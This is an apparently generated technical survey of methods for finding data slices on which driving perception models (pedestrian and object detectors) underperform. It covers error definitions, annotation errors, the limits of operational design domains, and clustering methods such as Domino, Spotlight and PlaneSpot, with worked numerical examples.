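# Automatic discovery of underperforming data slices in driving perception models

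## What a data slice is and why average accuracy hides failures

An automated vehicle relies on perception models, neural networks that turn camera images or laser-scanner (LiDAR) measurements into a description of the vehicle's surroundings. Engineers evaluate such a model on a test set, a collection of recordings in which people have marked the correct answers, and usually summarise how often the model is right in a single number. A model can score well overall and still fail often on one recognisable kind of input, such as pedestrians partly hidden behind parked cars.

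A slice is a subset of the data whose members share some property; some papers call it a "subgroup". An error slice is one where the model's error rate is clearly higher than its overall error rate. Slice discovery methods search a model's errors for such slices, usually without a predefined list of conditions to compare.

### What counts as an error

Detection and segmentation are the two common perception tasks. In detection, the model draws a rectangle (a bounding box) around each object and assigns it a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In segmentation, the model assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. In both tasks, the model can make many correct and incorrect predictions on a single image.

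Evaluators score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. They usually measure agreement by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) follow the common rule for pedestrians. They discard detections below a chosen confidence threshold and match the rest to annotated boxes at an intersection over union of at least 0.5. An annotated pedestrian without a match is a miss, or false negative, and a detection without a match is a false positive. The miss rate is the fraction of annotated pedestrians that are missed.

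A detector's error rate depends heavily on the threshold used. F2DNet, one of the detectors compared, missed 3.6% of pedestrians with no threshold and 39.5% of the same pedestrians at a threshold of 0.75.

The evaluation unit, the thing that counts as right or wrong, must also be chosen. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows it to be an annotated object, a region that the model wrongly reported as an object, a region where the predicted outline is inaccurate, or the whole image. In the example that follows, the unit is one annotated pedestrian.

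### How an average hides a weak group

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 60 of them partly hidden by parked cars. The detector misses 5% of all the pedestrians but 30% of the partly hidden ones.

| | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 940 | 32 | 3.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The partly hidden group makes up 6% of the pedestrians and 36% of the misses. The overall miss rate is a weighted sum, 0.06 × 30% + 0.94 × 3.4%, so each percentage-point change in the group's miss rate moves the overall rate by only 0.06 points. If the detector missed 60% of the partly hidden pedestrians instead of 30%, the overall rate would rise only from 5% to 6.8%. A modest increase in the miss rate for the other 940 people would have the same effect, and an engineer couldn't tell from the overall rate alone which had happened.

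Measured results are similar to this example. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained the detector YOLOv8x on KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, and found that it missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians, compared with 3% of fully visible ones.

Sometimes the average leaves out the weak group. CityPersons is a standard dataset for pedestrian detection, and researchers usually report results on its "reasonable" subset, which excludes anyone less than 65% visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists published scores of detectors up to 2022. The detector that did best on the reasonable subset had a log-average miss rate of 8.7% there and 32.6% on the heavily occluded pedestrians outside it. This metric is a geometric mean over nine settings that trade misses against false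 alarms, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the plain rates above. Feifel and colleagues point out that the excluded pedestrians can include someone standing directly in front of the vehicle.

A bad average can also mislead by hiding large differences between slices. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector over the same 187,544 annotated objects. Both sensors missed 31.2% of the objects overall, but the figure was 5.2% within 10 metres and 58.3% beyond 50 metres.

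### The formal problem

Write $u$ for an evaluation unit and $\ell(u)$ for the model's error on it, here 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. A membership function $g$ gives each unit the value 1 if it belongs to the slice and 0 if it doesn't. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, take a fixed model and a labelled dataset and look for functions $g$ that satisfy

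$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(u) \mid g(u)=1] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(u)] + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a margin that the user sets. They add a second requirement in words: the slice should be as coherent as possible, so that a person can interpret it. The dataset has to be separate from the training data, because a deep network fits its training data almost perfectly and its few errors there carry little information about new inputs.

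*DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines an underperforming slice by comparing it with the rest of the data instead of with the whole dataset. If the slice makes up a share $p$ of the data, its gap to the overall rate is $(1-p)$ times its gap to the rest. For the 60 hidden pedestrians, these gaps are 25 and 26.6 percentage points, so the choice hardly matters. For a slice that covers half the data, the gap to the rest is double the gap to the overall rate, so a fixed margin can flag the slice under one definition but not the other.

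The inequality is useless without the second requirement. If $g(u)=1$ exactly when the model is wrong, the resulting set contains all 50 misses and nothing else, so its error rate is 100%, the highest possible. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) accordingly call the error condition "trivially satisfied" in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. An engineer learns nothing new from the set, because the 50 misses were already known and no one can tell whether a 1,001st pedestrian belongs to it until the model has succeeded or failed on that pedestrian.

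Forbidding that one set wouldn't help. Any 18 of the 50 misses combined with any 42 of the 950 detections form a mixture with the same size and the same 30% miss rate as the partly hidden group. There are astronomically many such mixtures, and the error rate can't distinguish the one that corresponds to a real condition. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people interpret discovered slices, uses a random sample of misclassified images as its baseline because the sample has a high error rate and is unlikely to be coherent.

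So coherence almost entirely determines which slices are selected, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it. Eyuboglu and colleagues require a slice to match a concept that a human expert would understand. Many methods approximate this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for inputs so that similar inputs lie close together. Yu and colleagues score a slice by how densely its members are linked as near neighbours among the embeddings. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks slices by combining a similar measure of closeness with how consistently the model gives the same wrong answer, partly because some discovered slices reflect noise rather than systematic failure. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) defines a slice as coherent if the model is wrong for the same reasons throughout it, and approximates this by checking whether the same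 training examples influenced the predictions.

Failures with the same cause may not fit a single condition that people would describe. For example, a detector might miss a distant pedestrian and a half-hidden one because too few pixels are visible in both cases, although most people would consider distance and occlusion different conditions.

### From preset labels to no labels

Methods differ mainly in how much a person must specify in advance. In those that require the most, the evaluator names the conditions and compares error rates between them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did this for eight detectors and 194,909 pedestrians, using labels for leg position, elbow position, body orientation and the visibility of 17 joints. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for a head joint.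 Pedestrians with their legs together, who are often standing still, had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than those with their legs apart.

This is the most reliable way to answer a question somebody has already thought of, but it would have missed the leg effect if nobody had decided to label legs.

A label also needs to match enough data to be useful. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, tagged 1,000 driving frames with preset risk conditions. Two frames (0.2%) matched night and three (0.3%) matched glare, too few to draw conclusions about either condition.

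A plausible risk label does not guarantee an error slice either. The small detector in Hüger's trial missed 95.5% of the annotated pedestrians in randomly chosen frames, but only 87.3% in frames chosen for high risk. One likely reason is that the tags for small, occluded and crowded pedestrians came from the detector's own output, so a frame in which it detected nobody could not receive them.

In partly automatic methods, a person lists attributes and an algorithm searches their combinations. An attribute is a named property with a fixed set of values, such as occlusion or time of day. SliceFinder and SliceLine, two of these algorithms for tabular data, return slices as rules, such as "pedestrian, more than 90% occluded". Cao and colleagues searched combinations of distance, number of LiDAR points, visibility and object class. One rule they found was "far, sparse, pedestrian". Both sensors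 missed 82% of the objects that fit this rule, 2.63 times the overall rate.

The evaluator doesn't have to guess which conditions interact, and the result comes with a description. However, the search can be very large. Ten attributes with four values each allow 9,765,624 different rules if a rule may use any number of the attributes. *HiBug2* (2025), a method of this kind, identifies this combinatorial explosion and the quality of the attributes as central difficulties.

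Each image also needs attribute labels, which increasingly come from vision-language models that relate images to text. CLIP, the best-known example, computes embeddings for images and phrases in one shared space, so a program can label an image by picking the nearest of several phrases. Other vision-language models take an image and a question and return a text answer.

Some failures can't be described as a combination of attributes. Zhang and colleagues argue that tags handle relations badly, such as where an object sits relative to its neighbours or what it resembles. They instead have a language model describe whole conditions in a sentence, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and a vision-language model judge how well each image region fits. The evaluator no longer has to list what to check, but the search is still limited to conditions the models put into words.

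At the extreme, some methods define slices without any labels. They take embeddings and errors and look for regions where errors are dense. Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, is one example. These methods can find hidden slices, which are groups whose common property nobody recorded. The standard example is medical: models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had come to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, and they often failed on patients without one. Many X-ray datasets don't record drains, so comparing existing labels would not have exposed the problem.

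Discovery methods that rely on embeddings, though, return a group of images without a name. Gannamaneni and colleagues object that closeness in an embedding only loosely ensures that images belong together, so a developer may not know which concept unites the group or what new data to collect. The group can also contain only some of the images that fit the concept people see in it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites evidence that models that do badly on a discovered slice often do fine on the full set of images that fit the concept.

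Some findings are real but irrelevant. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes a search through an image classifier's errors on cars whose results include photographs taken from inside a car, which a company like Waymo has little reason to care about.

Data slices can only reveal failures on cases that the test set contains, whether the slices are defined by labels or found by clustering. If the test set contains no pedestrians in wheelchairs, neither method can reveal that the model misses them.

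### From a slice to a limit on where the vehicle drives

A developer who finds an error slice can either collect more data and retrain the model or keep the vehicle out of the conditions in which the errors occur. Describing the second option requires some terms from safety engineering.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to operate. The SAE J3016 standard defines it in terms of environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. An ODD might cover motorways in daylight and dry weather. An exclusion is a stated condition, such as heavy fog, that is removed from the ODD and under which the system must not operate.

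*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) stresses that an ODD can only be a coarse description in human terms, because nobody can specify a street scene down to its pixels. A rule based on attributes such as weather and road type fits easily into such a description, but a region of embedding space doesn't, at least until somebody works out what it contains.

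*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) argues that a smaller ODD lowers the risk, but its boundaries remain uncertain and the vehicle has to monitor whether it is still inside them. Slices and exclusions both need a membership test, a procedure that decides whether a given input or situation belongs. A slice's test may use the annotations in the test set, and the formal definition in Yu and colleagues explicitly lets $g$ depend on the correct answer. A vehicle on the road has no annotations. "Pedestrians hidden behind parked cars" therefore works as a slice but not as an exclusion, since the vehicle would have to notice the very people its detector misses. The vehicle could instead check for "streets with cars parked along the kerb".

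A triggering condition is a condition in the driving environment that brings out a weakness of the system and can lead to a hazard. The term comes from ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a stop sign with an unfamiliar design. The network never saw similar signs in training (the weakness), the new sign appears (the triggering condition), the network fails to recognise it, and the vehicle may not stop. If the network mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, no hazard follows. Calling something a triggering condition is therefore a claim about causes, while finding an error slice shows only that errors are more frequent in one part of a dataset.

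Errors in a discovered slice may not be more frequent than average outside the dataset used to find it. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians everywhere, with no weak group. A set of ten pedestrians will still show three or more misses about 1.2% of the time, so a search through 10,000 such sets should find over a hundred with a miss rate of 30% or worse. Anyone who wants to rely on slice discovery in a vehicle therefore needs to know whether the slices are stable (they hold up on new data) and interpretable (people can correctly say what they contain), and whether any of them can become exclusions from the operational design domain.

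## Preparing the error data: what to count and which data to use

Slice discovery starts from a table with one row per evaluation unit. Each row holds an error label and a description of the unit, such as an image crop, an embedding or a list of attributes. Engineers fill in this table before searching, and their choices limit which slices the search can return.

### Turning detections into right and wrong

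A predicted box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with an annotated box is at least 0.5. If a pedestrian's annotated box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right, the boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000. The IoU is 0.6, so the detection counts as correct. If the predicted box is 14 pixels too far right, the IoU is 0.48 and the detection counts as wrong.

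When a detector places a box badly around a pedestrian, this usually counts as two errors, a miss for the pedestrian and a false detection for the box. A plain list of misses doesn't distinguish this pedestrian from one who triggered no detection. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a tool for finding and inspecting slices of detection errors, separates the two cases by treating an IoU between 0.2 and 0.5 as a partial detection. Zhang and colleagues treat badly placed boxes as a separate kind of unit and also allow a graded error, 1 − IoU, instead of 0 or 1.

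The driving dataset nuScenes matches 3D boxes by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU. *AmodalBox* (2026), which describes a method for drawing 3D boxes automatically, notes that errors in box size do not affect this score. Without a safeguard, 0.72% of the method's boxes had more than 20 times the normal volume for their class. If the error label comes from centre distance alone, no search can find a slice of wrongly sized boxes.

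Misses are easier to describe than false detections. Each miss has an annotated object of a known class, so the same attributes apply to all of them. Every missed pedestrian has an age and a clothing colour, but a litter bin mistaken for a pedestrian has neither. Gannamaneni and colleagues left false detections out of their search because the attribute list would have to cover most other objects that could appear in a scene, and their parts.

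Zhang and colleagues divide misses by the number of annotated objects and false detections by the number of predictions. The false detection rate can be uninformative. For example, one of their failure descriptions is a dumpster that looks like a truck. Every predicted truck that is really a dumpster is wrong by definition, so the error rate of that group is 100%. An engineer would rather know what share of dumpsters the detector correctly ignores, but measuring that requires annotated dumpsters.

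Zhang and colleagues compared misses with false detections on a benchmark of slices that experts had defined in advance. For each slice, they took the ten units that a method ranked as the best fit and calculated the share that belonged to the slice. This precision in the top ten averaged 0.79 for misses and 0.64 for false detections. HiBug2, which searches combinations of attributes, showed a similar drop, from 0.72 to 0.51.

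### Objects or whole images

Researchers designed many slice discovery methods for image classifiers, which output one prediction per image. Applying such a method to a detector requires reducing all the boxes in an image to a single error label. Zhang and colleagues adapted FACTS, one of their baselines, by marking an image as wrong if any box in it was wrong.

This dilutes local failures. The earlier detector misses 3.4% of ordinary pedestrians and 30% of partly hidden ones. If the misses are independent, the rates below apply to street scenes with 20 ordinary pedestrians and to scenes that also contain one partly hidden pedestrian.

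| What the engineer measures | 20 ordinary pedestrians | The same plus one partly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate per image | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Images with at least one miss | 50% | 65% |

Counted per object, partly hidden pedestrians have almost nine times the miss rate of the others. Counted per image, the ratio is about 1.4 by the first measure and 1.3 by the second. The first ratio is low because the 20 ordinary pedestrians, most of them detected, far outnumber the partly hidden one. With the second measure, occasional misses among the ordinary pedestrians are enough to make half of the comparison images count as wrong.

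Zhang and colleagues tested the effect with a single description, "faces partially hidden by objects". They kept the language model and the vision-language model fixed and changed only the unit of analysis. Precision in the top ten was 0.80 with object-level analysis and 0.60 with image-level analysis. The error rate also rose more steeply with object-level analysis as images fitted the description better, with a slope of 1.32 against 0.84. They attribute the gap to dilution, which is plausible given the arithmetic above, but the difference in precision is only two results out of ten, so the test is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

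The full benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of combining errors by image. The object-level method scored 0.73, while FACTS and HiBug2, which both combine errors by image, scored 0.28 and 0.63. The gap between those two shows that other differences between the methods matter too.

The whole image is still the right unit when the suspected cause affects the whole frame, such as glare or dirt on the lens.

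### Why size and distance take over

Cao and colleagues measured a miss rate about eleven times as high for the most distant objects as for the nearest. A search that ranks groups by error rate will therefore tend to return distant objects first, followed by groups that combine long distance with other attributes.

The IoU rule adds to the problem. A horizontal shift of 4 pixels reduces the IoU to 0.82 for a box of 40 by 100 pixels but to 0.43 for one of 10 by 25, so the same error counts as a miss only for the small pedestrian.

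Distance can also make an unrelated attribute look harmful. Suppose a detector misses 40% of distant pedestrians and 5% of near ones, and a tenth of all pedestrians are distant, so the overall miss rate is 8.5%. A slice of 200 pedestrians in dark clothing contains 150 distant ones. Based on distance alone, we would expect 62.5 misses in this slice (0.4 × 150 + 0.05 × 50). If the detector misses 64, the slice's miss rate is 32%, nearly four times the overall rate, but clothing explains almost none of the difference.

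Gannamaneni and colleagues removed pedestrians with small bounding boxes before the search. They argued that size would otherwise dominate the results and leave nothing new to learn. Small crops are also so pixelated that neither people nor CLIP can label age or gender reliably. They also considered small pedestrians less relevant to safety because they are probably far away, which gives the vehicle more time to brake.

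The last argument is the weakest, because a box can be small for reasons other than distance. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.75-metre adult standing 50 metres away is 35 pixels tall. If a parked car hides all but the top 50 centimetres of someone 15 metres away, the visible part is 33 pixels tall. If a dataset's boxes enclose only the visible part of a person, a size filter that removes the distant pedestrian also removes the nearby one, whom a car at 50 km/h would reach in about a second. Children also have smaller boxes than adults at the same distance. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge the exception for occlusion in a footnote and include occlusion in their search on BDD100K, a driving dataset that records it. However, that search covers only the occluded pedestrians whose boxes were large enough to pass the filter.

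A less drastic option is to keep size as an attribute and compare pedestrians of similar size. Gannamaneni and colleagues did this by sorting the remaining pedestrians into ten size groups with equal numbers in each. Where LiDAR measures distance, engineers can also tell whether a person looks small because they are far away or because something hides them.

Object size doesn't dominate the results under every test. Zhang and colleagues keep a description only if errors become more frequent as objects fit it better, and "very distant cars" failed this test because the trend was inconsistent. The inconsistency may come more from the vision-language model that judged the fit than from the detector. Yan and colleagues found that their models often mistook a tiny detection for a large part of the image, even when the prompt included its relative size.

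### Cropping an object or keeping its surroundings

Once the unit is an object, the engineer has to choose how much of the surrounding image to include. Gannamaneni and colleagues cropped each pedestrian tightly and padded the crop to a square, so that CLIP would label only the pedestrian. This works well for attributes such as clothing colour, but it removes background, such as a shop window behind the person, that might explain why the model missed them.

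Yan and colleagues keep both. For each detection they take the box itself and a context region twice its size. They cut three slightly different crops from each region, expanding the sides by random amounts of up to 10%, and compute an embedding of every crop with BLIP-2, a vision-language model. They then average the three embeddings for each region and join the two averages into one longer list of numbers:

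$$z(u) = \left[\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} f(d_i),\ \ \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} f(c_i)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder, $d_i$ are the crops of the detection and $c_i$ are the crops of its context. They later cluster this list. In one example, a car detector reported three barrels as a car. The tight crop shows only the barrels, but the larger one shows them in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably explains the mistake.

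Using the whole image as context can make the groups too broad. Yan and colleagues compared their results with those of ConceptSlicer, a method that records which kinds of object appear in an image. ConceptSlicer grouped all images containing a motorcycle, whether or not the motorcycle was involved in the error. Context-aware crops gave a narrower group in which the detector had mistaken motorcycles for cars or motorcycles had blocked the view of a car.

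That comparison relies on looking at example images from PASCAL, a dataset of everyday photographs rather than vehicle recordings. The fixed ratio is a problem for the many small objects in driving data, because doubling a box 10 pixels wide adds only a few pixels on each side. Yan and colleagues themselves warn that small detections may get too little context and end up in inconsistent slices.

### Training images and wrong annotations

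A network makes few errors on its training images, and those errors are weak evidence of how it will fail on new ones, but researchers sometimes search training images when data is scarce. Gannamaneni and colleagues searched 3,475 images from the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, combining the 2,975 training images with the validation images. The segmentation model they examined was trained on Cityscapes and failed on only about 1.5% of the pedestrians, while a detector they tested on BDD100K's validation images failed on 5.7%. The tasks and datasets also differ, so the gap may have causes other than the use of training images. Still, slices from the Cityscapes run partly describe what the model failed to memorise, and it may fail on different cases in a new street.

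Validation images solve that problem but still contain annotation errors, which can pass for model errors in several ways:

- If an annotator overlooked a pedestrian, a correct detection of that pedestrian counts as false.
- If an annotator labelled a statue as a pedestrian, a detector that correctly ignores it gets a miss.
- If the annotated box is in the wrong place, a correct prediction can count as both a miss and a false detection.

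Missing labels can also hide real failures. If the annotator and the detector both overlook a pedestrian, the miss rate doesn't count the detector's error.

These errors are common in driving datasets. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 annotated pedestrians. Leaving out very small people and areas KITTI marks as "don't care", they found 228 pedestrians with no box and another 156 with a badly placed one. They estimate that the original labels miss or misplace 18% to 49% of pedestrians, depending on the minimum size and how sure the annotators had to be.

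*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the check to all object classes in KITTI and to three other datasets. At least 11 people voted on the class of each object. The table gives the counts for the two driving datasets as percentages of the original annotations. "Clear cases" are objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the voters largely agreed.

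| | Missing | Badly placed | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 22,710 (57.4%) | 7,167 (18.1%) | 1,026 (2.6%) |
| KITTI, clear cases | 961 (2.4%) | 2,174 (5.5%) | 479 (1.2%) |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,385 (3.8%) | 85 (0.1%) |
| Cityscapes, clear cases | 2,229 (3.6%) | 1,318 (2.1%) | 56 (0.1%) |

The KITTI figure is high partly because the new annotators followed a different policy and also labelled objects in the "don't care" areas. The fall from 57.4% to 2.4% shows that most of the missing objects are small or ambiguous. Detectors also do worst on small and partly hidden objects, so slice discovery can return a slice of small pedestrians that mixes real failures with gaps in the labels.

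Confident false detections are especially worth checking for annotation errors. In their 2026 work, Penquitt and colleagues ranked the false detections of the detector Grounding DINO by its confidence score. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, 57% of the flagged detections on KITTI and 28% on Cityscapes pointed to annotation errors. Among all false detections, including those with low confidence, the share was below 2% on both datasets. Checking the most confident ones by hand is therefore a low-effort first step.

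A detector can also learn to reproduce the omissions in its training labels. YOLOv8-L, trained on KITTI's original annotations, had an average precision (a standard detection score out of 100) of 74.7 on the original labels and 26.7 on the corrected ones. Grounding DINO, which was not specialised for KITTI, scored higher on the corrected labels, at 39.4 compared with 29.2 on the originals. Some of YOLOv8-L's drop may come from the "don't care" areas, but an engineer with only the original labels could not see the rest.

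Annotation errors can form a coherent slice of their own. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) examined boxes that annotators had fitted to LiDAR points. A rotating LiDAR typically takes 100 milliseconds to complete a scan, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time. Annotators often seem to have fitted the box to points from one moment, while the dataset assigns the box to another. In two public driving datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, and fast-moving objects were the worst affected.

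If the annotated box for a car 4.5 metres long is shifted 2.5 metres lengthwise, its IoU with the correct box is only 0.29. A detector that located the car perfectly would therefore be marked wrong, and a search could report "fast-moving vehicles" as a slice with a high error rate. This slice would be coherent and would recur in new data annotated the same way, so it would show the usual signs of a real weakness. Justo Miro and colleagues also found that correcting the boxes changed benchmark scores by more than a new leading method typically improves on the previous one.

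Engineers can catch some of these problems by inspecting slices. When six specialists in driver assistance and automated driving tried VISLIX, one of them noticed that, in an airport slice, the model had detected cars the annotator had missed. But in the KITTI pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling did more harm than good. The cheapest procedure, which asked people only whether a box contained a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors.

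### Conditions that the data lacks

Even a large, perfectly annotated test set can lack a rare condition, and no search of that set will find the model's failures on the missing condition. If one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, a test set of 1,000 pedestrians has about a 90% chance of including no wheelchair users. A set of 100,000 would include about ten, but those ten might be a single person, because consecutive frames from one drive show the same people.

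Language models can suggest a condition that nobody recorded, but testing it still requires enough examples. Zhang and colleagues could neither confirm nor reject the condition "cars occluded severely by trees" because too few cars in their data matched it.

A few examples can also produce a misleading number. One specialist who tried VISLIX suspected that snow affected the car detector and ran a text search for it. The resulting slice had 5 false detections and 8 misses, with a recall of 0.27, which implies that the detector found only 3 of 11 annotated cars. However, the search covered only the detector's errors, and the tool then added correct detections whose embeddings were close enough. Cars in snow that the detector found could easily have been left out, so the true miss rate in snow may be much lower than 73%.

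## Finding slices by clustering embeddings

Most methods that cluster embeddings follow the same basic steps but differ in what they treat as similar and how they use the model's errors.

### The common procedure

The search usually takes four steps:

1. A neural network computes an embedding of each evaluation unit. The network is often CLIP, but it can also be the model under test, whose last hidden layer supplies the numbers.
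2. An algorithm shortens the embeddings, which typically contain several hundred numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data varies most. UMAP, a common alternative, tries to keep each unit close to its original neighbours.
3. A clustering algorithm groups units that lie close together.
4. The method ranks the clusters by how badly the model does on them, and a person or a language model examines the top few to work out what they contain.

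*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a procedure for image classifiers that adds a step before clustering, subtracting the average embedding of each image's class from the image's own embedding. This is meant to reduce the influence of the main object, so that the clusters depend more on its surroundings. A vision-language model then describes a collage from each cluster in five words, the most important first.

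A method that clusters all units and then compares error rates finds an underperforming group only if that group happens to form its own cluster. If the embeddings separate pedestrians by clothing or background, for example, partly hidden pedestrians would be spread over many clusters, each with an ordinary miss rate.

Clustering only the errors avoids this problem, but a cluster's size is then a poor measure of risk. Suppose a detector misses 4% of 900 pedestrians by day and 14% of 100 pedestrians at night. The daytime cluster would contain 36 misses and the nighttime cluster 14, even though the detector is 3.5 times as likely to miss a pedestrian at night.

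Another option is to append the error to the embedding as one more number. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the other numbers contribute far more to the distance between units. If an embedding has 128 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two random units averages 256, and the difference between a miss and a detection adds only 1.

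### Domino's error-aware mixture model

Domino gives errors more weight by building them into the clustering. It extends a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points. Domino assumes that each unit arises in this way:

1. The unit belongs to one of $\bar{k}$ slices, and to slice $j$ with probability $\pi_j$.
2. Its embedding $z$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$.
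3. Its true class $y$ comes from a distribution $p_j$ over the classes.
4. The class $\hat{y}$ predicted by the model under test comes from a separate distribution $\hat{p}_j$.

Within a slice, Domino treats the embedding, the true class and the prediction as independent of each other. It then looks for the parameters that maximise the log-likelihood of the $n$ units:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{\bar{k}} \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(z_i;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)\, \big[\, p_j(y_i)\, \hat{p}_j(\hat{y}_i) \,\big]^{\gamma}$$

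The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between coherence and error. With $\gamma = 0$, the formula describes an ordinary Gaussian mixture that ignores errors. With a large $\gamma$, the clustering groups units with the same true class and prediction even if they look quite different.

For example, suppose two slices contain equally many annotated pedestrians, and the detector misses 90% of those in slice A and 10% of those in slice B. A new missed pedestrian looks much more like those in slice B, so its embedding has 1,000 times the density under slice B's normal distribution as under slice A's. With $\gamma = 1$, the miss favours slice A by a factor of only 9, so the pedestrian goes to slice B. With $\gamma = 10$, the factor is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, so the pedestrian goes to slice A despite its appearance.

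Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10. They advise lowering it if the slices seem incoherent and raising it if the model does not underperform on them. A value of 10 is less extreme than it looks because the true class and the prediction contribute only two factors, while the embedding term contributes many more. Domino first shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers and uses a diagonal covariance, so the embedding term is a product of 128 densities.

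An algorithm called expectation-maximisation fits the model by alternating between two calculations. Given the current slices, it computes the probability that each unit belongs to each slice:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(z_i; \mu_j, \Sigma_j)\, [p_j(y_i)\,\hat{p}_j(\hat{y}_i)]^{\gamma}}{\sum_{l} \pi_l \, \mathcal{N}(z_i; \mu_l, \Sigma_l)\, [p_l(y_i)\,\hat{p}_l(\hat{y}_i)]^{\gamma}}$$

It then re-estimates the parameters of each slice from all the units, weighted by these probabilities. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started the slices from groups of similar embeddings, the resulting slices mixed false positives with correct predictions. So they instead start each slice with units from a single cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts how often the model predicts each class for each true class.

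The fitted mixture describes the whole dataset, including groups where the model does well. Domino fits 25 slices and returns those with the largest gap between true and predicted classes, $\sum_c |\hat{p}_j(c) - p_j(c)|$. For a slice of annotated pedestrians with a 30% miss rate, the gap is $|0.7 - 1| + |0.3 - 0| = 0.6$.

This ranking can miss slices whose errors cancel out, because it compares class totals instead of individual predictions. Suppose half of a slice is missed pedestrians and the other half is background regions that the detector reported as pedestrians. Pedestrians then make up half of both the true labels and the predictions, so the gap is zero even though every prediction is wrong. Starting the clusters from single cells of the confusion matrix makes such mixed slices less likely.

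Finally, Domino names each slice by averaging the CLIP embeddings of its members, subtracting the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picking the best match from thousands of candidate phrases.

### Other definitions of closeness

Domino divides up the whole dataset, whereas d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one compact region with a high average loss (a graded measure of error). They use the last hidden layer of the model under test as the embedding $x_i$ and give each unit a weight

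$$k_i = \max(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\, 0)$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the region and a larger $\tau$ makes it narrower. The algorithm adjusts both to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum size. Without that minimum, the region could shrink to the single worst unit. For images, d'Eon and colleagues settled on 2% of the dataset, because much smaller regions showed no common theme and much larger ones took in too much. To find another region, the algorithm lowers the loss of the units it has already covered and searches again.

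*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which also starts from the last layer of the model under test but compresses it to two numbers per image. The model's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by an adjustable weight, becomes a third number. With so few numbers, the others are much less likely to outweigh the confidence. PlaneSpot then clusters the images with a Gaussian mixture and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, which favours neither tiny clusters nor very broad ones. The 60 partly hidden pedestrians from the earlier example, 18 of them missed, would score 0.3 × 18 = 5.4. A cluster of three missed pedestrians would score 3, and the whole test set of 1,000 would score 2.5.

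*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that doesn't use clusters. For each class, it trains a linear support vector machine (SVM) on CLIP embeddings to separate the model's correct predictions from its errors. The direction perpendicular to the SVM's boundary runs from easy images to hard ones, so every image gets a difficulty score. If the errors share a simple pattern, the SVM also does well on images it was not trained on, so its accuracy on those images measures how consistent the failure is.

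The method was tested on a model that judged age from faces. In its training data, most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images the SVMs flagged as errors. This is a favourable case for the method, because a single cause explained most of the errors in each class. If a detector misses both partly hidden pedestrians and pedestrians in dark clothing, a single direction for the class "pedestrian" has to combine both causes.

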